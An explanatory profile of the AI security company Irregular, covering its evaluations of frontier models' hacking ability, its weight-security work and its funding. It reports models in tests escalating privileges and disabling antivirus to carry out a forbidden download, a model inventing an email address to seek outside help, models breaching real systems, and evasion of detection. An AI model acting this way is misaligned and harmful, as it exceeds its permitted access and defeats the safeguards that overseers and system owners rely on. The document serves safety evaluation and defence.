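# Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs): how the AI security company expects to make AI safer, and how it is paid for

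## What is Irregular, and how does it expect its work to make AI safer?

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests how well advanced AI models can hack into computer systems, and how well the models themselves withstand attack. Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, founded it in November 2023 and run it from Tel Aviv. It was called Pattern Labs until September 2025. Lahav came from IBM, where he worked on Debater, an early AI system that debated people. Nevo served twelve years in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, then sold a start-up and set up a Google research team that spots forest fires in satellite data. The two met through debating at Tel Aviv University, according to Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*. Nevo said the company had 50 employees in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026).

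Its main customers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Irregular lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as customers, along with government agencies in Europe and the United States. The developers mostly buy pre-deployment evaluations, which test what a model can do or how well it withstands attack before it is released. In a capture-the-flag exercise, one of the simpler tests, the tester hides a line of text on a server and the model passes if it breaks in and retrieves the text. More elaborate tests need a test environment, a set of simulated computers and networks with no intended connection to real systems. The environment might simulate a company with staff accounts, a file store and antivirus software. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's system card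 for GPT-5, for example, cites Irregular's evaluations. Irregular is a third-party evaluator, meaning it is not part of the developer, but the developer pays for its work, as a firm pays the outside accountant who audits its books.

The rest of the work protects the models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. One defence is confidential computing, which uses hardware that protects data and code while a machine processes them, even from the machine's operator. A developer could then run its model in a rented data centre whose staff can't read the weights.

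Theft matters for safety because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who gains access to the system can remove many of those protections fairly easily. This is why Lahav said "you can't be safe if you're not secure" in *The AI Security Landscape*, a February 2025 talk with Sella Nevo. (Sella Nevo, of the research institute RAND, is not Irregular's Omer Nevo.) Security is necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a perfectly guarded model can still do harm on its owner's instructions.

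### The chain from early access to ready defences

Irregular describes its mission in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* as "protecting the world in the time of increasingly capable and sophisticated AI systems". It calls its field frontier AI security, which covers security problems that appear first in the most advanced models, such as one AI agent persuading another to abandon its task.

A mission that broad leaves open how a testing company in Tel Aviv protects anyone. For that one needs its theory of change, the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants. A charity that hands out mosquito nets, for instance, expects families to sleep under them, fewer mosquitoes to bite and fewer children to catch malaria. Irregular's chain, pieced together from its founders' interviews and its announcements, has five steps:

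1. Frontier developers meet new security problems first, because they have the most capable models first.
2. A firm that works inside their release process sees those problems early.
3. Realistic simulations let the firm measure both what a model could do to others and how the model withstands attack.
4. The measurements warn the developer and show which defences are worth building.
5. The defences are ready before governments and ordinary companies deploy equally capable models.

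Outside reporting supports the middle part of this account. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired Irregular to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent it. The last step is a prediction, and so far the only support for it is statements from the company and its investors.

### One release, worked through

Suppose a developer is about to release a stronger model than the one it sells now. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as at least thousands of simulations, run on the new model and on a baseline for comparison, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario Irregular has used, the model helps a malicious employee at a medium-sized firm. It has to survey the firm's systems, find private keys, get into a production database, extract data and try to avoid detection.

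In an invented example, A succeeds in 2 out of 1,000 runs and B in 30. An attacker can keep trying, so it helps to divide the cost of one attempt by the success rate. At $20 an attempt, a successful theft costs on average $10,000 with A and about $670 with B. Irregular's *Publications* page describes this measure, expected cost per success, as a complement to the success rate because a capability that looks rare may still be cheap to use.

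Then B plays the victim, as the fictional firm's file assistant. The tester acts as an intruder who has broken into the staff chat and orders B to download a file from the internet. The tester checks whether B refuses or searches the files for a password that would let it comply. Lahav described a real run of this kind in *Securing the AI Frontier*, a late-2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, one of Irregular's investors. The model found a password that someone had left in a document, used it to gain more and more privileges, and switched off Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, which had been blocking the download.

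The developer of B now has a warning, and can give B more training in refusal, monitor it more closely, restrict its release or delay it. Irregular can help the developer choose by adding a defence to the simulation and running the scenario again. Suppose an alarm that goes off whenever an agent opens a file containing passwords cuts B's successes from 30 to 4. The developer adopts the alarm, releases B and describes the tests in the system card. A year later, a hospital gives an agent with B's abilities access to patient files. If the alarm also works there, and somebody has adapted it to the hospital's systems in time, Irregular's testing has helped make the hospital's agent safer.

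### The "temporal niche"

Irregular begins with the AI developers, whereas most security start-ups would begin with a hospital or a bank. Lahav explains this choice as a "temporal niche". The company picks its market by who will run into a problem first, rather than by industry or size. He told Sequoia Capital that working closely with the developers lets Irregular see what is coming six, twelve or twenty-four months ahead, so that it has solutions when everyone else needs them. Omer Nevo told Ynetnews that the problems he sees in the labs interest fewer than 20 organisations today, but that he expects 200 to care about them later, and then 20,000.

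There is also a simpler, commercial reason. Nevo said security managers already have twenty companies claiming to solve each known problem, so he and Lahav chose problems the managers did not know how to approach. This choice fits both the company's safety argument and its business plan, and the commercial benefit does not count against the safety argument.

A test in the last days before release, however, cannot give anyone six months' notice of that model, because ordinary customers can start using it on release day. Part of the longer warning could come from the trend across successive models. Nevo describes telling labs that, at the present pace, their systems will reach a given risk within a few months. The rest would come from slow adoption, since a hospital that can buy access to a model today may take a year or more to trust it with anything important. Irregular's niche therefore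 narrows as businesses adopt models faster.

### Measure first, then defend

Lahav argues for measuring which AI abilities are improving, and how fast, before deciding which defences to put in place. He distinguishes harm from extreme harm. In late 2025, models could already help swindlers steal from pensioners, but they could not yet take down several parts of America's critical infrastructure together, leaving cities without power and hospitals unable to work. How long that gap lasts determines which defences make sense and in what order.

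A monitor strict enough to stop every suspicious action will also stop many legitimate ones. Lahav thinks that if developers impose such controls years too early, they do real harm to innovation without improving security. Measurement helps developers work out which defences work as they are, which need adjusting and which must be built from scratch. He expects trouble with anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. If a clerk normally opens twenty files a day, opening two thousand would trigger an alert. Nobody yet has a settled picture of what an AI agent normally does in a day, so there is no firm baseline for spotting unusual behaviour.

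Lahav would weigh the tests themselves in the same way. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, borrows the principle of proportionality from European Union law. A summary by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) lists the principle's three criteria: suitability, necessity and balancing. An evaluation is suitable, for example, if it yields enough information about a specific risk. That information is weighed against the burden on the developer, which includes computing power, engineering effort and delay.

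Measuring first makes sense as long as there is time to act on the measurements. If a new defence takes eighteen months to build and the dangerous ability arrives in six, a developer that waits for evidence will get its defence a year late. Lahav said in 2025 that he thought there was still some time, but he has since become more pessimistic about the timing. In his 2026 essay *The End-State Fallacy*, he argues that AI is now scaling offence faster than defence, and he sets out what a strategy of "Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration" would require. The name implies a deliberate effort to speed up defensive uses of AI relative to offensive ones. Measurement still has a place in such a strategy, but waiting for it has become riskier.

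### Who builds which defence

Lahav thinks an outside firm should build the defences around a model, including the controls on an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) and the protections in the business that uses it. He leaves the defences inside the model to its developer, because training a model to refuse requests or resist manipulation means changing its neural network, which the developer controls. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him, *Irregular emerges from stealth as an AI security company* (2025), he favours outside firms because there are too many industries and settings for any one lab to cover.

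This division is not strict in practice. Nevo told Globes in 2026 that Irregular was helping to train models to make them safer, which is work on the developer's side. Irregular also studies what happens inside a model to build defenses outside it. In its simulations, it records the network's internal activity and everything the model does to its surroundings, then uses both to build classifiers, programs that sort activity into attack and non-attack. Lahav is betting that one can often detect that something is wrong without fully understanding why the network did it.

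### Where the chain could break

The first premise, that developers meet new problems first, holds best for problems that come from a model's capabilities, since nobody else has the model yet. It is weaker for problems that come from how people use models. For example, a hospital that connects agents from three suppliers to its booking system may hit failures that no developer has seen. Lahav's own point about the number of settings also suggests that the premise is weaker here.

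Irregular depends on AI developers for access to their models. Ynetnews quotes Lahav as saying that Irregular's system connects to their development pipelines and that the company gets models early. Irregular would lose some or all of that early access if a developer moved its testing in-house or handed over only a nearly finished model. Confidentiality also limits what Irregular can share. Lahav would not discuss GPT-5.1 with the newspaper because of agreements with customers, so some of what Irregular learns can reach the hospital only through a product, if at all.

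Irregular's simulations have to predict what happens in the real world. Its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that testing one skill at a time falls short because real attackers chain many tasks together, so Irregular runs long scenarios. But the Windows Defender run took place in what Lahav called a toy environment, and he did not expect to see anything similar in the wild yet. Models can also recognise a test. During a capture-the-flag exercise set by Irregular, one model worked out that it was in a competition and tried to email the organisers for help, at an address it had made up. A model that treats a test as a game may behave more or less dangerously against a real target. More realistic tests would help, but they sometimes require internet access, which in 2026 let models in Irregular's tests attack real systems.

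Developers then have to act on what they learn, and some of the most discouraging evidence about whether they will comes from people at or close to Irregular. Lahav and Sella Nevo said in February 2025 that many of the dangers in their earlier report on the theft of model weights still lacked an adequate response. They also said the field had not agreed on red lines, the levels of hacking ability at which a developer must switch on its protections. Without an agreed red line, a jump from 2 successes to 30 is alarming but doesn't oblige any developer to act. Omer Nevo describes a similar problem with distillation, in which a rival copies a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. He says people laughed at the warning until the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have done it to OpenAI. By his account, the incident changed minds when the warning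 had not, which is a problem for Irregular's approach because it depends on developers acting on early warnings.

Finally, the defences have to work for organisations other than the developer. An alarm on password files probably works elsewhere too, because such files look much the same everywhere. A classifier trained to recognise attacks in one simulated network may do badly in a hospital with thirty-year-old equipment and agents from several suppliers. Lahav accepts that some monitoring will need customising for each user, and a hospital is much less likely than OpenAI to have the time and staff to do it.

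## What has it done for developers, and to protect model weights?

Most of Irregular's public record is about testing, and OpenAI has published the most detail. Irregular says OpenAI cited its evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, three models from 2025. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* adds OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, OpenAI gave Irregular's tests their own section in the system card for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes full scores for what was then its most capable model.

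### Three sets of tests

Irregular gave Astra three sets of tests. The 22 Atomic Challenges each test a single skill, such as mapping a network, exploiting a flaw in a program or avoiding detection. CyScenarioBench has ten long operations in which the model must plan an attack, carry it through several stages and recover when something fails. FrontierCyber, the newest, tests the model against real software and hardware, including phones and databases. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) dates FrontierCyber's release to late June.

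Irregular built FrontierCyber because the older tests had become too easy for the best models. On Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag exercises from Stanford, the best models went from single-digit success rates to almost 100% in about two years, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Many older tests also reuse published flaws, so a model may pass by remembering the answer. OpenAI saw something like this on a different benchmark, when Astra failed to exploit the old flaw it had been given, recalled another published flaw and used that one instead.

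Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains the new design. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the model's starting point. On a phone, for instance, the model might control an app with no special permissions and have to obtain one of the user's files. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. As in a capture-the-flag exercise, the testers use a hidden piece of text to check whether the model succeeded.

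They also leave markers for partial success. They might install an app with a unique name on the phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the reasoning of a model that controls only the browser, the model has probably found a new flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

### What GPT-6 Astra could do

Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, which it had already tested for Sol's release. The figures count challenges that the model solved at least once. They come from OpenAI's card and two of Irregular's accounts, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

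| Tests | Sol, at its own release | Sol, in the comparison with Astra | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic Challenges | 22 of 22 | not given | 20 of 22 |

Astra solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%), a large jump between two successive models. Astra's successes also cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token (the unit of text by which developers charge). Sol scored only 10% at its own release, most likely because the benchmark has changed since then. Irregular revises FrontierCyber as the underlying software changes and warns against comparing scores from different versions, so 15% is the fair figure to compare with Astra's 38%.

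Some of those successes relied on zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. One would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

Astra was about as good as Sol at evading detection, with an average success rate of 52% on the evasion tasks against Sol's 51%. It failed two of the Atomic Challenges, and both must have been evasion tasks, since it had a perfect record in the other two areas. This is mildly good news for organisations that monitor their networks closely.

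Defenders can also learn from the tests how fast they need to be. In one challenge, Sol had to escape from a restricted environment for running code. It found a fix that the software's developers had added to their public code 55 minutes before the test began, and guessed that the installed version still had the problem. Sol completed the challenge within five hours of the fix appearing. Ordinary users got the corrected version four days later. Software makers that publish fixes before shipping them may now be giving attackers a head start of several days.

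### SOLVE, a scale of difficulty

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) offers a scale from 0 to 10 for the difficulty of security challenges, because solving nine out of ten means little unless one knows how hard they were. An evaluator who knows the solution rates how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge the task takes. A formula then combines the four scores into one close to the highest of them, because a task with simple code and a very difficult exploit is still very difficult. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve anything below 4. Scores from 4 to 6.9 call for an experienced researcher, scores from 7 to 8.9 for an expert, and higher scores for someone at the top of the profession.

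SOLVE+, a later extension, scores whole operations, and its published formula shows how the combining works. Suppose one step of an operation scores 3.0 for developing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden. The score for the step is

ln(e^3.0 + e^1.9 − 1) ≈ 3.2

Each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so the easier part adds only 0.2. (The −1 is there so that a part with a score of zero adds nothing.)

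Irregular's worked example is a ten-step espionage operation. MITRE, an American non-profit, modelled it on the methods of a hacking group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scores 3.4, and the ten steps together score about 4.6. Irregular scores the planning separately, at 4.2, and adds a fifth of that, for a total of 5.4. So a newcomer could manage any single step, but the whole operation takes someone with experience.

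Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it. These results are encouraging for a method that doesn't need a competition, but the sample is small and Irregular picked the challenges itself. The company also concedes that two experts may score the same challenge differently, and that challenges that are hard for people may not be hard for models.

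SOLVE cannot grade FrontierCyber, because nobody knows the solutions in advance. Irregular instead predicts the difficulty of each challenge from features such as the complexity of the system and how closely other researchers have already examined it. The results suggest that these predictions are rough:

| Predicted difficulty | Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
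| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular advises reading the results across the whole suite, and the totals seem more trustworthy than the difficulty labels. The zero on Elite challenges is also weak evidence, because there are only seven of them and a model with a 10% chance of solving each would fail all seven almost half the time.

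### Other developers and the British government

Anthropic's use of SOLVE differs from OpenAI's arrangement because a developer can apply the scale to tests it runs itself. Irregular (2025) said in a press release that Anthropic had used SOLVE to vet Claude 4 for cyber risks and that the British government also used it. Irregular also says that Anthropic describes its use of SOLVE in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

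Outside reporting confirms that Irregular works with the British government, but not that the government uses SOLVE. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, tests them on 95 capture-the-flag tasks. Irregular and another firm, Crystal Peak Security, helped the institute build the advanced tasks.

Irregular says that Google DeepMind researchers used its platform in their 2025 paper on the emerging cyberattack capabilities of AI, and cited the company. This is evidence that another developer found Irregular's simulations useful, but it doesn't make the paper's conclusions Irregular's.

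In February 2026 Irregular published a study with Wiz, a cloud security company whose chief executive is one of Irregular's investors. The study compared AI agents working with and without human guidance. The comparison matters because the scores above mostly measure what a model does alone. A criminal with some skill could steer a model away from dead ends, so one that fails a test by itself may still be dangerous with his help.

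### What a thief would escape

Someone who stole a model's weights would escape nearly all the safeguards that this testing is meant to guide.

Astra is a good example because OpenAI has described its defences in some detail. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also runs programs that look for misuse, applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts, and uses monitors that can halt unauthorised actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

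Apart from the refusals, these defences depend on OpenAI's own systems, so a thief's copy of the model would run without them. The thief could also train away the refusals. Running a large model independently is routine for anyone with enough hardware. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular used machines it had arranged itself to run a model with 750 billion parameters (the learned numbers), whose weights are public.

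Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers, so the scores better indicate what someone who stole the model's weights could do with it than what a customer could do.

### The RAND report on securing weights

Lahav co-wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. The report describes 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, ranging from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribed employees, tampered hardware and physical break-ins. A developer that guards only against hackers on the internet would leave some of these routes open.

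The report also defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the fifth the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. A developer with excellent protection against outsiders would not reach the third level if it let several hundred engineers download the weights to their laptops, because any of the engineers could leave with a copy.

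Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses the RAND report's levels to recommend how well to protect models that reach particular dangerous abilities. A recommended level is a target, which a developer may not have reached.

### Keeping the weights sealed while the model runs

In 2025 Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a trained model using confidential computing. The company says the aim is to protect both the model's weights and the privacy of users' data.

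Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the move. To run the model, however, a computer has to decrypt them, and at that moment someone who controls the machine could copy them. Systems for confidential inference close this gap in roughly the following way:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the data centre.
2. A processor there sets up a sealed area of memory and loads the software that will run the model.
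3. The processor signs a record of exactly which software it has loaded.
4. The developer's key server checks this record, and releases the decryption key only if the software matches an approved version.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the sealed area. It also decrypts each user's question there, and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

The developer no longer has to trust the data centre's staff, but it must trust the maker of the processor, the approved software, and the people who approve new versions of it. A bug in the software or a flaw in the chip could still leak the weights. An attacker with physical access might learn something from the chip's timing or power use. An insider who can approve updates could approve a malicious one.

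OpenAI took a related step in 2026, when it began encrypting Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model's weights, and tightened access to them. It does not credit Irregular with the idea. Encrypting the saved copies also does not mean that OpenAI keeps the weights sealed while Astra is running, the harder problem that the white paper addresses.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a model's weights are perfectly secure, customers can train an imitation on its answers, which is called distillation. This is easy to confuse with the theft of weights because both give someone else a capable model. A thief gets an exact copy, while a distiller has to supply his own model and computing power, and his imitation will be weakest on the subjects he didn't ask about.

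The defences also differ. Confidential computing does not protect against distillation, because the distiller never accesses the weights. A developer has to look for suspicious patterns of use instead, such as thousands of accounts asking related questions. This is difficult because, as Nevo told Ynetnews, each question may be legitimate.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that they could copy machine-learning models using only the models' answers, so the newspaper is too generous in crediting Irregular with being the first to identify the danger. Nevo says that he and Lahav have discussed it since the day they founded the company. They may well have been early in warning AI developers about it, but the public evidence for that is their own account.

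### Did any of it change a decision?

Astra is the best case to examine here, because OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities, a Critical model needs stronger protection during development and before release.

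Irregular's tests were probably not the reason OpenAI rated Astra Critical, since their results alone would have made a weaker case for the rating. A Critical model must be able to attack hardened systems, meaning those with strong defences in place. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did. In their tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

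The two sets of tests were set up differently, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents (agents working under its direction), while Irregular reported testing it without public internet access. Irregular had reason for this precaution. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told four developers in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests.

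When OpenAI explained the Critical rating, it cited public and private benchmarks and the work of experts, but did not name Irregular. Irregular's scores may have been among the private benchmarks. Another cause of the delay was that OpenAI had paused some training after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a separate test.

There is less evidence that Irregular's findings influenced decisions about earlier models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High", the rating below Critical, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says only that its results "help contextualize" that choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives Sol the same rating. Irregular had found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which is consistent with the rating but doesn't show that the finding influenced it.

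The testing can make people safer whatever OpenAI does with its models, because it finds flaws that the makers of the affected systems can fix. Irregular says it has reported all the flaws that Sol found to the parties concerned and is reporting those that Astra found. It has withheld the details because some systems may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't yet check how much good this has done.

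Secrecy about a developer's response to a test is harder to justify. A warning from Irregular may have led OpenAI or Anthropic to add a monitor or postpone a launch, but confidentiality agreements would probably keep Irregular from saying so. The developers could use one more sentence in the system card to name any safeguard they added because of an outside test, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

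## Why did Pattern Labs take venture capital, and what changed when it became Irregular?

In 2023 the founders asked industry contacts which security problems they couldn't solve and offered to work on them for free, according to CTech's *We’re aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026), an interview with both men. This got them their first work with AI developers and led to work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

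### From a grant to a $1.5 billion valuation

In February 2024 Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder, recommended a grant of $6.8 million over two years to Pattern Labs. Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs* (2024) gives the purpose as software and analysis to reduce the security risks of "advanced and emerging technologies", and lists the grant under global catastrophic risks. Even divided among the 25 employees Pattern Labs had by September 2025, the $3.4 million a year would have been $136,000 each, so the grant could have covered a large part of the early payroll.

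By 2025 the developers were paying too. The founders told CTech that many of the people they had first helped were now senior decision-makers, and that the company signed several seven-figure contracts that year and became profitable "almost by accident". Irregular doesn't publish accounts, and it is unclear whether the profit includes income from the grant, which ran throughout 2025. If it does, fees alone may not have covered the company's costs.

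In September 2025 the company announced its new name and $80 million of venture capital, nearly twelve times the grant. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later for many times what they paid. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that Sequoia Capital first invested $30 million, then a few weeks later joined Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures and several individual investors in a second round of about $50 million. WSGR, Irregular's law firm, confirmed that the deal had closed. Irregular's announcements gave no valuation, but Fundable's *Irregular*, a start-up database entry, lists one of $450 million for the day after the funding was announced.

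A year later, investors were discussing a valuation more than three times as high. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported on 23 September that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round at $1.5 billion. The newspaper did not give the amount being raised, and the round was not yet final. Neither Irregular nor the two funds appear to have announced since then that it closed, so it is possible that nobody has invested at that valuation.

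The talks followed the incidents in which models reached real systems from Irregular's test environments. Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients over the incidents and that more people were applying for jobs there. Irregular had 40 employees when CTech interviewed the founders in 2026 and 50 by September, twice as many as a year earlier.

### Was Pattern Labs a nonprofit?

Pattern Labs appears from the records to have been a commercial company from the start, not a nonprofit that later turned commercial, even though it received a grant in 2024.

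TrademarkDir's *PATTERN LABS* shows that Pattern Labs Tech Inc., a corporation with a Delaware address, applied for the American trademark in June 2024, four months after the grant, and claimed to have used the name since July 2023. The same corporation later applied for the name Irregular in Britain, as the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/044* (2025) records. There is no sign that a separate charity handed its work over to a new company. "Inc." doesn't establish that the corporation was for-profit, since American nonprofits can use it too. By the time of the British application, however, Irregular had sold shares to investors, which a nonprofit can't do because it has no owners.

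Philanthropic funders sometimes give money to businesses. In a call for proposals copied by Granted AI, a directory of grants, the funder allows restricted grants to projects inside for-profit companies, though it expects them to be rare. The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on the agreed purpose. Pattern Labs was therefore very probably a for-profit company when it received the grant. Incorporation papers from before February 2024 would show whether it was.

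Open Philanthropy describes its payment as a grant and does not mention receiving shares. If it received none, its return is whatever safety the work produced, and the rise in the company's value has gone to the founders, the investors and any staff who hold shares.

### What Irregular sells, and to whom

According to Ynetnews, most of Irregular's revenue comes from research that AI developers pay for, and some comes from governments, including the British government and the European Union. In late 2025 the total was "millions of dollars a year".

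The separate research projects gradually turned into a product called Voyager, named after the space probes. Irregular uses it to find new ways of attacking AI systems, investigate them and develop defences. Pattern Labs was already recruiting an engineer for a similar tool, which was meant to connect to developers' systems and reduce more than 10,000 transcripts of test runs to specific conclusions. The product matters commercially because Irregular can sell the same simulation to many customers, whereas a research project takes up researchers' time for only one.

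Accounts of Irregular's customers differ slightly. In September 2025 the founders named OpenAI and Anthropic as sources of revenue, and a couple of months later Ynetnews added Google. In September 2026, describing the past year, Nevo told Globes that "Google and OpenAI have become our clients". This can't be literally true of OpenAI, which was already paying Irregular by September 2025. He may have meant larger contracts, or the translation may be loose. It could be true of Google, because Irregular's launch statement described Google DeepMind only as a user of its platform that had cited its work. Meta is on the current customer list but not in the 2025 accounts.

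### The bet on 20,000 customers

Ynetnews pointed out that perhaps ten companies develop advanced AI, so even a large increase in work for them would not bring the growth that venture investors look for. Nevo answers that he expects the number of interested organisations to grow from 20 to 200 and then to 20,000, within a year or two for some problems.

The valuations only make sense if something like this happens. If "millions" in revenue means less than ten million, investors in 2025 valued Irregular at more than 45 times its annual revenue. Suppose that, once growth slows, they would pay ten times. (The multiple is an assumption, and a generous or stingy market would change it.) Irregular would then need $150 million a year to be worth $1.5 billion, and the average customer would have to pay the following:

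| Paying customers | Average payment per year |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | $15 million |
| 20 | $7.5 million |
| 200 | $750,000 |
| 20,000 | $7,500 |

These payments would justify the price but give the new investors no gain. For those investors to triple their money, every figure in the right-hand column would have to triple.

Irregular's present contracts are too small for the first row, because ten seven-figure contracts would total less than $100 million, short of the $150 million needed. The developers could afford more, and their need for testing grows with each stronger model. But a developer that spends $15 million a year on outside tests could instead hire many testers of its own or go to a competitor. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'*, reports that a rival called Alice attacks models for Anthropic and Google to find weaknesses, and has raised $140 million.

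Governments might be part of the next group of customers. Lahav told Sequoia Capital that many are anxious about depending on others for AI. A country that builds its own data centres and trains its own models faces much the same security problems as an AI developer, including the theft of model weights. Irregular has already worked on standards for securing such data centres. But the number of governments is limited, and they tend to buy slowly.

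At 20,000 customers, the price would be $7,500, which any company with a serious security budget can afford. But Irregular would have 400 customers for each of its 50 employees, so the product would have to work with very little help from a researcher. That is hard to reconcile with Lahav's view that some monitoring will need customising for each user. Irregular could hire more people or sell through other firms, but both would reduce its profit.

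Irregular's sales forecast also depends on ordinary companies needing an outside supplier. Lahav recalled that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects a hundred security agents for every agent doing productive work, partly because Huang doubts that developers can build security into the models. Lahav agrees that companies will need many agents to watch other agents, but thinks developers can make significant progress on the models themselves. If he is right, that progress will improve safety but somewhat reduce Irregular's expected sales.

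The forecast may also be behind schedule. About a year after Nevo made it, the customers that Irregular names are still AI developers and governments, though it may have sold defences to banks or hospitals without saying so. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, the investor's own case for the deal, concedes that AI adoption outside large or cloud-based companies is still early and that the market for securing it is young.

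Irregular's reported price is not an oddity, since other investors are paying similar prices. Method Security, which makes AI tools that test defences the way an attacker would, raised $140 million at a $1.4 billion valuation in December 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*. But Thrive Capital co-led that round as well, and two investments by the same fund in the same market are weak evidence that the customers will come.

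Investors could also profit without Irregular reaching 20,000 customers if another company bought it. Ynetnews expects Irregular to follow Wiz, which took money from Sequoia and was later sold to Google. A large technology company might pay billions for Irregular's staff and simulations. But some of the most likely buyers are also customers. If Google bought Irregular, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably stop giving it their unreleased models.

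### Why a company?

Lahav and Nevo have said a lot about why they started Irregular, but neither seems to have explained publicly why they chose a company over a nonprofit. Lahav came closest when Ynetnews asked whether they had seen the financial potential. He said the attractions were a fascinating problem, the chance to make sure AI benefits humanity, and "enormous commercial potential". He said giant companies appear when the infrastructure of work changes, as it did with the personal computer and the internet, and that the opportunity doesn't last long.

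Nevo spoke of a chance "to build the next Palo Alto", meaning Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest cybersecurity companies. Speaking to CTech, the founders also mentioned CrowdStrike and Check Point, two other big security firms. With these companies as models, they were unlikely to set up a charity. They also compared Irregular to early OpenAI, as a lab that does applied research, but OpenAI was a nonprofit then, so that comparison does little to explain why they took venture capital.

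The company was making a profit when they raised money. They told CTech that the turning point was a remark by Anthropic executives, "You are worth the two hours a week that we spend with you," which made them realise how large the opportunity was.

The founders may have had other reasons for taking venture capital, though these are inferences. Irregular needs people who understand both AI and advanced hacking, and Lahav says the labs pay their best technologists hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up can't match those salaries, but unlike a nonprofit, it can offer shares that might become very valuable. Building a defence and selling it to thousands of businesses also takes engineers, salespeople and support staff long before it brings in revenue. Venture investors routinely fund this, whereas a philanthropist might be reluctant to subsidise security software for a bank.

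Testing alone gives Irregular much less reason to be a company rather than a nonprofit. Philanthropic money funded the testing at first and customers paid for it later, but a nonprofit can charge fees too. If Irregular would have made a profit in 2025 without the grant, the tests were already covering their costs. The $80 million makes more sense as funding for the last step in Irregular's theory of change, getting defences ready for everyone else, and for the commercial growth that would come with it.

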